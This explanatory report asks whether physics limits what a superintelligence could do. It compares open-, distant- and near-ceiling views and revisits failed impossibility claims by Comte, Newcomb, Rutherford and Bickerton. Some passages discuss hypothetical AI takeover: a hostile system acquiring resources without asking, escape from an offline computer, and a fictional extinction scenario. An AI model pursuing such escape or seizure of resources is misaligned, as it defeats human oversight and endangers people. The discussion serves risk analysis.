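# Do physical limits bound the power of a superintelligence?

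## What counts as a physical limit

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such systems are hypothetical, and researchers disagree about when one might arrive. Speculation about what one could do ranges from curing ageing to enclosing the Sun in solar collectors, and some people assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could do anything. The laws of nature rule some of this out. People who argue about how much they rule out often misunderstand each other, because "limit", "power" and "control" each have several meanings.

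The definition sets a high bar. As a rough measure, the superintelligence described in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence themselves and hand it the problem, and no system could ever count as better than them. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing.

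In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson consider a stronger agent, one with any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by physical law. This is useful for proving limits, because no weaker agent can do what that agent cannot. But it is a poor guide to what a real machine could do, because an ability that requires unlimited computing power may be out of reach for anything that runs in a data centre.

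In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". US federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead, but the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the phrase means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in existing statutes. The rest of this report does not use "superintelligence" in that sense.

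### Intelligence, power and control

Here, intelligence means the ability to solve problems, and power means the ability to change the world. Someone can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other, like a brilliant mathematician in a locked cell or a dull head of state with an army.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think the whole debate should be about power in this sense. As evidence, they note that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* takes a similar view, saying that a superintelligence's power would depend on its cognitive capabilities, the technologies it invented and the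 resources it controlled.

It is therefore unclear how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, faulted Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples with fairly small advantages in technology and planning and with the same kind of brain. The example does show that a modest advantage can be decisive, but the conquistadors' advantage included ships and steel, so the example is weaker evidence about what thinking alone would achieve.

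A bill before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would ban any AI that out-thinks people in most fields, and also any AI that could wipe humanity out or leave it powerless, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The first criterion concerns intelligence and the second concerns power, so a system could meet one without meeting the other.

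Control is narrower than power. An agent controls something to the extent that it can bring that thing into a chosen state and keep it there. Anyone with a match has the power to burn down a dry forest but can't control which trees survive. In writing about AI, "control" often means human control over the system, such as audits, monitoring and off-switches, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use it that way. From here on, "control" means the agent's control over the world.

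### Physical, conditional and engineering limits

A physical limit follows from the laws of nature and holds for every agent, however intelligent. For example, a phone call between Spain and New Zealand has to cross nearly the full width of the Earth. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. So even through a perfectly straight tunnel, the caller's words would take about that long to arrive, and better equipment could not remove the delay.

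A conditional limit follows from physical law plus an assumption about the device or method, so an agent can escape it by using a device or method that doesn't fit the assumption. For example, because energy is conserved, an electric heater can turn one kilowatt-hour of electricity into at most one kilowatt-hour of heat. That is the most heat a room can get from a kilowatt-hour only if all the heat has to come from the electricity. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat indoors from the cold air outside, so it commonly delivers three kilowatt-hours of heat for each one it consumes, without violating conservation of energy.

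Engineering limits come from present materials, methods, cost or knowledge. A phone battery lasts about a day because of the chemistry manufacturers can currently produce at a price people will pay, not because a law of nature sets that limit.

The heating example can be pushed a little further, because all three sorts of limit apply to the same room. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the air outside at 0 °C, or 293 and 273 on the absolute scale. The second law of thermodynamics caps the heat that any device can move indoors, per unit of electricity, at the indoor temperature divided by the difference between the two:

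293 / (293 − 273) ≈ 14.7

The heater's limit of 1 is conditional, the heat pump's typical 3 reflects engineering, and 14.7 is the physical limit for moving heat between those two temperatures. Treating 1 as the physical limit would be wrong by a factor of almost fifteen, even though energy conservation seems to support it. It would also be wrong to conclude from the heat pump's success that no limit exists.

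To assess a claim that physics forbids something, we therefore need to check which task it concerns and what it assumes about the method. Both checks are useful when reading the list of limits on a superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues give. The list includes the speed of light and bounds on how fast matter can compute and how much information a region can hold. It also includes Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which constrains a computer only to the extent that it erases information. Other limits on the list are the time that real experiments take when no simulation is precise enough to replace them, and the time and energy it takes to move matter around. Some of the limits are mathematical. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Other mathematical limits concern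 only the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate methods often do far better on the cases that come up in practice.

Even the firmest limits derived from present theory could be mistaken, because physicists know the laws of nature only as well as experiments have tested them. AISafety.info's *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* points out that Newton's theory of gravity had extensive observations behind it before relativity replaced it.

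### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any agent could reach. Headroom is the gap between present human performance and that ceiling. Heninger and Johnson observe that headroom can be small either because the task is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

Tic-tac-toe is their example of an easy task. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. The game is always a draw if neither side blunders, and a child can learn to play without blundering. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child, because humans can already play the game perfectly.

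For the hard kind, consider guessing a fair coin before someone tosses it. Whatever method the guesser uses, suppose it yields "heads" with probability *p*. The coin lands heads half the time regardless of the guess, so the chance of being right is

*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½

and *p* drops out. A child scores 50% in the long run, and so does any superintelligence. Headroom is zero again, but this time everyone is stuck at the bottom together.

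The coin example also shows that a ceiling can depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. The calculation assumes that the guess carries no information about how the coin will land. But a real coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so an agent that used a camera to measure its speed and spin just after it left the thumb could in principle guess correctly more than 50% of the time. The 50% ceiling applies to guesses made in advance, without such measurements. Changing what the agent may observe changes the task, and perhaps the ceiling too.

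Even an ideal agent's ceiling can be far below perfection. AIXI, a mathematical model of such an agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal in the sense that no agent can expect more reward on average across all those possible surroundings. Another agent may do better in a particular case, and AIXI would still predict only half of all fair coin tosses correctly. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations exactly.

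### Three questions that run together

Arguments about the limits of superintelligence tend to mix up three questions. For a given task, let *h* be the best human performance today, *c* the ceiling that no agent can pass, if there is one, and *d* the level of skill at which a system could use the task to cause a catastrophe. The three questions are whether *c* exists, how far it is above *h*, and whether it is below *d*.

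Some ceilings on performance exist, since no system can predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance. People who take the danger of superintelligence very seriously accept that there are limits. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* says that an advanced system "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent", though it predicts that such a system would hugely outperform humans in science, strategy and persuasion. But we can't infer anything about the limits on other tasks from the coin example.

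How far the limit lies above human ability has to be worked out task by task. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that limits on predicting the weather or the behaviour of societies may well be real, but that humans are not necessarily close to them. One reader of Heninger and Johnson objected that their post confused whether limits exist with whether humans are near them. The reader argued that an AI able to do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each at a hundred times normal speed, would be far above humanity without being omniscient.

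Yudkowsky and Soares roughly calculate how much faster than a brain existing hardware could run human-style thought. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If it takes a thousand sequential switchings to do the work of one neural spike, the hardware could think 10⁹ / (10³ × 10²) = 10,000 times faster. The calculation covers only speed and assumes that somebody knows which steps to run. It also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, which they expect to be short, though nobody has established its length. Still, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that brains are near the physical limit for speed. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, predict that trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting political events and at persuading others to act against their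 own interests. The two claims are compatible because the room for improvement can vary greatly from one ability to another.

The hardest question is whether the ceiling rules out the dangerous abilities, and general lists of limits do little to answer it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain. Such lists are no more helpful for harmful abilities. For example, the light-speed limit does not rule out breaking into a power grid, which does not require faster-than-light signals.

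Small headroom does not make a task safe either, because the danger level *d* can lie below *h*. For example, humans already know how to build nuclear weapons, so a proof that no agent could design much better ones would be little comfort. A ceiling on one task also blocks only the plans that depend on that task. A casino makes money every year even though it cannot predict where the roulette ball will land. Similarly, an agent that cannot predict who will win an election might look for a plan that works whoever wins.

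### Why the answer matters for risk

Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe rely on people getting something right, such as the system's goals or the safeguards around it. A physical limit would protect people even if they got those things wrong. If known physics put every catastrophic ability out of reach, a superintelligence with terrible aims would be a much smaller problem. Engineering limits offer less protection. Better methods and new knowledge can overcome them, and a superintelligence would be good at producing both, so these limits might hold for decades or for only a week.

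The burden of proof is also heavier for anyone who finds physics reassuring, because they must show that limits block every route to catastrophe, while a single open route is enough for the danger to remain. But assuming there are no limits at all is also a mistake, since there is no point in preparing for an opponent that can do anything. If a hostile system would have to run slow experiments, move heavy things and draw power from somewhere, its plans would take time and leave traces, and defenders would know where to look.

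## Three positions on the ceiling

Most people who argue about the ceiling on a superintelligence's power hold one of three views. The open-ceiling view is that nobody should assume a ceiling, because present science may be wrong about the limits. The distant-ceiling view is that known physics does set limits, but they are far above anything humans can do. The near-ceiling view is that trained people already come close to the best any agent could do at many important tasks.

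### The open ceiling

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the classic case for distrusting declared limits. He thought that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke blamed two habits of mind. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to believe what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", the decisive facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster makes no allowance for them.

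A physical limit can turn out to be wrong only through a failure of imagination, in which people overlook the possibility that the known laws of nature will change. A failure of nerve is mistaking an engineering limit for a physical one, and engineers can prove that mistake without any change in those laws.

According to AISafety.info, the laws of physics are the only hard limit on a superintelligence, but our understanding of those laws may be wrong. A superintelligence that found such an error might do things we now believe impossible. For example, if faster-than-light signals turned out to be possible, it could affect places that light sent from here would never reach.

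The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that something is impossible depends on a theory, and on somebody's judgement about what the theory forbids.
2. Experts have gone wrong on both counts. Newton's theory of gravity failed in some conditions, and scientists with the right theory have misjudged what engineers could build.
3. Physics still has open questions, so present theories may be wrong somewhere too.
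4. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding such errors, and at finding methods that nobody has thought of.
5. So a present-day claim of impossibility should not count as a ceiling on what a superintelligence could do.

Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes a more combative version. "Sober thinkers" object that some feats in speculative writing, such as escaping from a computer with no network connection, might be physically impossible. The "speculators" reply that everything looks impossible to a mind not smart enough to see how to do it, and compare us to a chimp who could never have predicted a helicopter.

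The strength of that reply depends on what the claim of impossibility covers. In the heated room example, "a cleverer agent would find another device" is a good answer to the heater's limit of 1, because heat pumps exceed it. It doesn't answer the second-law limit of 14.7, which already covers every device that moves heat between those two temperatures. An agent could beat that limit only if the second law were false, and being better at designing devices doesn't make that more likely.

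The first four steps of the argument also don't fully support the last. They make any particular ceiling uncertain, but they don't show that it probably doesn't exist. New physics can add limits as well as remove them. Under Newton's mechanics, a rocket with enough fuel could in principle have reached any speed. Einstein's theory corrected Newton's and introduced a maximum speed, which ruled out something that physics had seemed to allow.

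In the chapter "Space, the Unconquerable," Clarke himself accepted the speed of light as a real barrier and argued that it would keep distant human colonies from ever forming a single society.

### The distant ceiling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Kaj Sotala summarises in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Doubting that there is much room for better kinds of thought therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence through faster thought or more thinkers.

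The case for a distant ceiling draws on several authors:

1. The laws of physics bind every agent, superintelligences included.
2. Human brains have limits of their own that have nothing to do with the best possible thinking, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy that a body can spare.
3. Machines escape most of these constraints, and several of their advantages grow as computers improve.
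4. So the best machine performance could far exceed the best human performance at many tasks.
5. Groups with fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning have come to dominate other groups. A superintelligence could therefore be overwhelmingly powerful without reaching any ceiling.

Biology supports the claim about brains quite well. Sotala adds that signals travel slowly in neurons, that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as neurons multiply, and that the channels that carry a neuron's electrical signals are unreliable. He sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly the level our biology allows. AISafety.info notes that evolution can't plan ahead, explores only some of the possible designs and has few materials to work with. These limits show that thinking machines better than brains are possible, but they don't show that better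 thinking helps with every task, and the fair coin is a case where it doesn't.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over human ones. A program can take in and output information quickly, think faster on better hardware, and hold far more in working memory. It can also move from one computer to another. Its owners can copy it exactly, including its memories, and the copies can share what they learn almost directly. For example, a digital surgeon could pass forty years of experience to a thousand copies within hours, while a human surgeon's students have to start again from textbooks.

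They also estimate how fast these advantages might grow. Hardware has given about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, spending on it has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

or roughly tenfold growth each year. Ten more years of that would multiply the effective supply by ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for every copy that can run today. This is an extrapolation, though, and the same authors expect growth in any finite system to slow eventually. A large number of copies is also no guarantee that the copies can solve a problem together which one of them can't solve alone.

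Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect a superintelligence to get close to the physical limits. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story of human extinction that ends with a superintelligence taking hydrogen out of stars for fuel and boiling the oceans to cool its machines. In their answer to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies speculative but say that running close to the limits is "an easier call". They have a point, since it is easier to predict that a strong chess player will win than to predict the moves. But we can predict the win because we have seen strong players win before, and nobody has seen a civilisation reach the limits of what physics allows.

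They add that it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence gets to the limits. This is right for the question of catastrophe, since their argument requires only that the ceiling be above the danger level *d*.

### Six kinds of limitation

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large collectives of AI systems. They are equally firm that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and give six kinds of reasons.

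| Kind of limitation | What Genewein and colleagues include | What could ease it (not in their table) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; Landauer's principle; Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation; the Bekenstein bound on the information in a finite region with finite energy | New physics; for Landauer's principle, computers that erase less |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies run at the world's own pace when no simulation is precise enough | Better simulations; many experiments side by side |
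| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter; building the others takes time, energy and materials | More energy and machinery, for the arrangements that are possible |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit both prediction and control | Better instruments, up to a point |
| Complexity theory | Some problems appear to need an amount of computation that explodes as they grow | Approximate answers; easier cases |
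| Logic | No program can decide for every program whether it halts; no workable set of axioms settles every question in arithmetic | Nothing for the general problem; many particular cases are solvable |

The six rows constrain a superintelligence to very different degrees. The speed of light is a strict physical limit, but the real-time row is partly an engineering limit, because someone could write a better simulation next year.

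The limit in the complexity row is easy to overrate. A courier planning the shortest round trip through thirty cities has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than a hundred trillion years. But that limit applies only to checking every trip. Ordinary routing software finds the shortest one almost at once because it rules out nearly all the others without checking them. Complexity theory does suggest that no method will work quickly on every large problem of this sort, but an agent rarely needs to solve every one.

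As Genewein and colleagues admit, we cannot easily infer from these limits which concrete abilities, such as "curing" ageing, a superintelligence could have, because we also need to estimate what each task requires. We could use the speed of light to calculate the delay on a phone call from Spain to New Zealand because we knew the distance, but nobody knows the equivalent of the distance for ageing. If the only way to test a treatment is to give it to people and see how long they live, each trial takes decades, and the limit in the real-time row means a cure is far away for any agent. If some chemical in the blood reliably shows within a year how fast a person is ageing, each trial takes a year, and thousands can run at once. The physical limits are the same in both cases, so we need biology to find out which one we are in.

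So the table is good evidence against omnipotence but poor evidence about anything more specific. Neither people who think the ceiling is distant nor sceptics can use it to show whether a feared technology is possible.

### The near ceiling

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people still in charge. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell predicts that the label will lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and "normal" does sound like "minor", which Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean. Genewein and colleagues treat the thesis as a real possibility.

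Most of the essay concerns the pace of change, but it includes an argument about ceilings:

1. What matters for risk is power, and people have gained power mainly through knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology.
2. Games such as chess are a misleading guide to machine ability. In chess the main thing that holds a person back is computation, which machines have in abundance.
3. In most other tasks something else holds people back, such as randomness in the events themselves or knowledge that nobody has yet gathered.
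4. At some of the most feared tasks, including political forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, trained people are therefore already close to the ceiling.
5. Improvements in AI affect the world only after somebody turns them into products and organisations learn to use them, which is slow.
6. So AI will give no agent a sudden, overwhelming advantage over people who also have AI tools.

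In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan separates computational, knowledge and intrinsic limits on human ability. Faster thought removes only the computational limits. A doctor with a rare case may lack the time to read every published report, but a machine can read them all. Reading faster doesn't help if nobody has tried the relevant drug on people, which is a knowledge limit. If a patient's recovery depends partly on chance, which is an intrinsic limit, predictions will have some error even with complete reports.

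Whether trained people are close to the ceiling at forecasting and persuasion is an empirical question that researchers have begun to investigate. The argument establishes only that some error is impossible to remove. An election forecaster who calls 80% of races correctly may face a ceiling of 82% or 97%, and we can't infer which from the existence of chance.

On the pace of change, Narayanan's slides give a sequence of four stages: the language model, a product such as a code editor with AI built in, early users who make simple apps for themselves, and a world in which software adapts to each person. He stresses that there is a gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether the products will be useful.

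The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies". A technology unlike anything before it could also have gradual effects. Also, slow adoption delays only what people choose to adopt. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware reached some 200,000 computers within days, without their owners choosing to install it. Slow adoption helped it spread, because many owners had not yet installed the update that would have stopped it.

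Another argument for a near ceiling is about prediction, and Sotala attributes it to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). An intelligent agent has to predict which of its actions will serve its goals, and the number of possibilities it has to consider grows exponentially the further ahead it looks. Past some point, then, a large increase in intelligence adds very little foresight.

A small calculation shows how severe this could be. Suppose an agent has ten options at every step and examines every sequence. Looking *n* steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ sequences. Give the agent a million times more computing power and it can look only

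log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6

steps further. But this is a conditional limit, because it assumes that the agent examines everything. If better judgement lets it discard all but two of the ten options each time, a budget of a million sequences reaches about 20 steps ahead (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000), where examining everything reached 6. Genewein and colleagues make the same observation about real systems: adding computation to a brute-force search fails even in chess, and the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

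However, better judgement can't supply missing information. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, even atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until no agent can predict the large-scale motion.

Sotala describes the prediction argument but does not accept that it leaves AI little room to improve on people. One of his reasons is that people can make an unpredictable subject predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and it is now among the professions where experts do well. Other subjects that look unpredictable to us might become easier to predict for an agent with better theories and more data.

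He also looks for signs that extra intelligence stops helping within the human range. A fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young Americans compared the top and bottom quarters of a group from the top 1% of ability. About 3% of the top quarter later got tenure at a leading US university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter, and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8%. So extra intelligence still seems to help at the top of the human range. But tenure goes to whoever beats the other candidates, and the study can't show how much a mind far outside the human range would gain.

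A narrower version of the near-ceiling view concerns technology. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that physicists understand energy production so well that whatever a superintelligence built would be something humans had at least considered. That may well be true, but it is a weak ceiling. People have considered fusion power for more than seventy years, and a superintelligence that made it cheap next year would still change the world.

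### The same laws at different distances

People with distant-ceiling and near-ceiling views agree about physics. Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose any law that Genewein and colleagues reject. The DeepMind table already includes the limits that the near-ceiling argument relies on. It lists economies and societies as things that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough, and it has a separate row for incomplete knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require faster-than-light signals or perpetual motion.

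Both camps accept that many tasks have a ceiling *c*, but they disagree about how far it is from the human level *h*, partly because they measure *h* differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the speed of a machine's thought with that of a single brain. Narayanan and Kapoor use trained people, especially teams, with simple software as their baseline. Genewein and colleagues use the highest baseline, tens of thousands of experts. Both camps could be right about the same system if it were far better than a lone forecaster but barely better than a good team with a spreadsheet.

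The camps also choose different tasks. A fast thinker can make and check many attempts at designing a molecular machine or finding a software flaw, but when forecasting elections it gets only one result every few years. There may well be a lot of headroom in the first two tasks and little in forecasting.

Even an agreed distance to the ceiling can mean very different amounts of power, depending on how many attempts an agent gets. Suppose the ceiling at predicting some market is only slightly above chance, and a superintelligence wins 51% of even bets of one dollar. Its expected profit on one bet is two cents. After 10,000 independent bets its expected profit is 10,000 × (0.51 − 0.49) = $200, with a standard deviation of about $100, so it has roughly a 98% chance of being ahead. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to this sort of accumulation when it says that small advantages can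 compound. But an agent that had to win one particular election, or defeat humanity at the first try, would get little help from a one-point edge.

### Where the three views part

1. **How much to trust well-tested physics.** On the open-ceiling view, even the best-tested law is a provisional guide to what a superintelligence could do. The other camps plan on the assumption that the laws hold.

2. **What past mistakes about impossibility show.** Clarke's followers read them as a warning against all declared limits. Their critics want to know how many of the failed limits were physical limits, and how many declared limits have stood.

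3. **Whether a greater mind has options we can't conceive of.** The speculators' chimp supports this only if we stand to a superintelligence as the chimp stands to us, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, since people can extend their abilities with tools.

4. **How close people are to the ceiling, and at which tasks.** This is the main quarrel between the distant-ceiling and near-ceiling camps, and general principles won't settle it.

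5. **How far computation can replace experience.** If simulation and existing data can stand in for most experiments, a fast thinker gains a great deal. If they can't, it has to wait for the world, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also argues in his account of what would limit a powerful AI.

6. **Whether unpredictability protects anyone.** A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a capable system would come up with plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The near-ceiling camp needs some reason to think that such plans are scarce, or too weak to cause a catastrophe.

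7. **Whether slow institutions would slow a hostile system.** They clearly delay a hospital that wants to buy software. It is much less clear that they delay a system that takes what it needs without asking.

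## Limits that fell and limits that held

People who distrust claims that something is impossible usually think of a few famous mistakes, while people who trust such claims tend to think of the impossibility of perpetual motion. In each case, the reasons for the claim matter as much as the claim itself.

### Stars, aeroplanes and atoms

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers might learn the shapes, sizes and movements of the stars but never their chemical composition. His reason, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, was that stars could be studied only by looking at them. Almost everything astronomers know about the composition of stars does still come from their light, but Comte badly underestimated how much information that light carries.

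Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, points out that the German optician Joseph Fraunhofer had already published descriptions of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum and found that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differed. In 1859, 24 years after Comte said "never", Gustav Kirchhoff matched a pair of the Sun's dark lines to bright lines from sodium in the laboratory and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about fifty stars and reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, though four of the nine came from misidentified lines.

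Working out how much of each element a star contains took far longer, because astronomers first needed a theory of the atom. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements and found far more hydrogen and helium than anything else, a result so surprising that she doubted it. Hearnshaw estimates that fully refuting Comte took about a century.

In his 1901 magazine essay *Is the Airship Coming?*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more mathematical argument against flying machines. He compared two machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much but has only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must hold up twice the weight. He inferred that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

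The geometry is correct, but Newcomb left speed out of the comparison. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can support its doubled load by flying √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

He also thought that a flying machine able to carry a man would need a new metal. A sheet of it twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres and, at 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, weighs 1,080 kilograms. Aluminium was therefore almost light enough. It wasn't stiff enough, but that didn't matter, because a wing doesn't have to be a solid plate. The Wright brothers stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires.

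The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, exactly eight weeks after Newcomb had published another pessimistic article on the subject. In that article, quoted by Today in Science History, he conceded that past experience did not necessarily point to failure. Elsewhere he claimed it was as well demonstrated as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would carry people long distances by air. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints a chapter in which Clarke says that Newcomb, on hearing of the Wrights' success, doubted that an aeroplane could ever lift a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights took up a passenger in 1908.

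Newcomb's judgement was better on other subjects. Congress had paid a party to try to bring down rain in Texas by exploding dynamite, and his 1901 essay sided with the scientists who had called the idea absurd. He also rejected the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", which is close to the argument from failed limits.

A few years after the first flights another astronomer, William Pickering, calculated how much power a faster aeroplane would need. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows as the cube of the speed. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour takes

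30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower

and Pickering concluded that, with the devices then available, aeroplanes had no hope of racing trains or cars. Engineers then built the engines. Before Pickering died in 1938 there were aircraft flying at 400 miles an hour, and the cube law was as true as ever.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made what is probably the best-known mistake in physics on 11 September 1933, when he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine". He limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available, but the cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out that qualification and reported that experiments had shown the hope of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

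His remark fairly described the method he knew. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Both are positively charged, so they repel each other, and nearly every proton missed. The accelerator consumed far more energy than the few hits released, and better accelerators would have narrowed that gap only slightly.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next day and thought of a different method, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some nucleus released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, and each of those went on to split another nucleus, the number of splittings would double at every step. After 80 doublings that makes

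2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know of a nucleus that behaved this way, and nobody did until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. A chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the Chicago reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. This hardly counts as a failed limit, because things with one chance in ten do happen. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a forum discussion, suggests that the estimate may have been reasonable, since every route to a nuclear weapon may have depended on there being enough uranium-235 on Earth. It makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and half of it decays every 700 million years. If people had evolved two billion years later, about an eighth of today's supply would have remained.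 Even so, the discussion finds no clear reason why Fermi said ten per cent and not two or fifty.

The same discussion cites Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age as a mistake that was hard to avoid with the knowledge of the time. In the nineteenth century, the most powerful energy source anyone could propose for the Sun was gravity, which releases heat as gas falls inward. For the Sun's mass *M* and radius *R*, this energy is roughly *GM*²/*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, or about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the supply would last about 10¹⁵ seconds, or some 30 million years. In 1862 Kelvin thought the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and he later favoured a figure nearer 20 million.

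Geologists thought the Earth looked older than that, and they were right. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which turns about 0.7% of the mass of the hydrogen it consumes into energy. The conservation of energy, which the calculation rested on, still holds, but Kelvin's list of energy sources was too short. He had allowed that there might be sources then unknown, though people who tell the story often leave this out.

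### Bickerton's Moon rocket

In 1926 Alexander Bickerton set out to show, with a calculation that is easy to repeat, that nobody could send a projectile to the Moon. Darling's *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)* describes him as a somewhat eccentric New Zealand astronomer.

To escape the Earth's gravity, an object needs a speed of about 7 miles a second. That is 11,265 metres a second, close to the 11.2 kilometres a second that the mathematician Conrad derives from the Earth's mass and radius. The energy of one gram moving at that speed is

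½ × 0.001 kg × (11,265 m/s)² ≈ 63,450 joules

and at 4.18 joules to the calorie this comes to 15,180 calories, which is exactly Bickerton's figure. He then took nitroglycerin, which he called the most violent explosive, and put its energy at less than 1,500 calories per gram:

1,500 / 15,180 ≈ 0.1

A gram of nitroglycerin has only a tenth of the energy needed to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry. Bickerton concluded that the proposal was "basically impossible".

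His numbers are fine, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel itself must reach the Moon. It can burn near the Earth, so long as it passes its energy to the payload, and ten grams of nitroglycerin contain enough energy to send one gram to the Moon. Clarke makes this point and adds that Bickerton had confused violence with energy. A mixture of kerosene and liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram than nitroglycerin does, but still only about 2,300 calories. That is less than a sixth of the required 15,180, so a better fuel alone would not have answered the argument.

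A rocket does have to lift some of its fuel part of the way before burning it, which makes ten to one too optimistic. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out the true cost decades earlier. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed *u* and needs to reach speed *v*, then for every kilogram that arrives, the mass at launch must be at least

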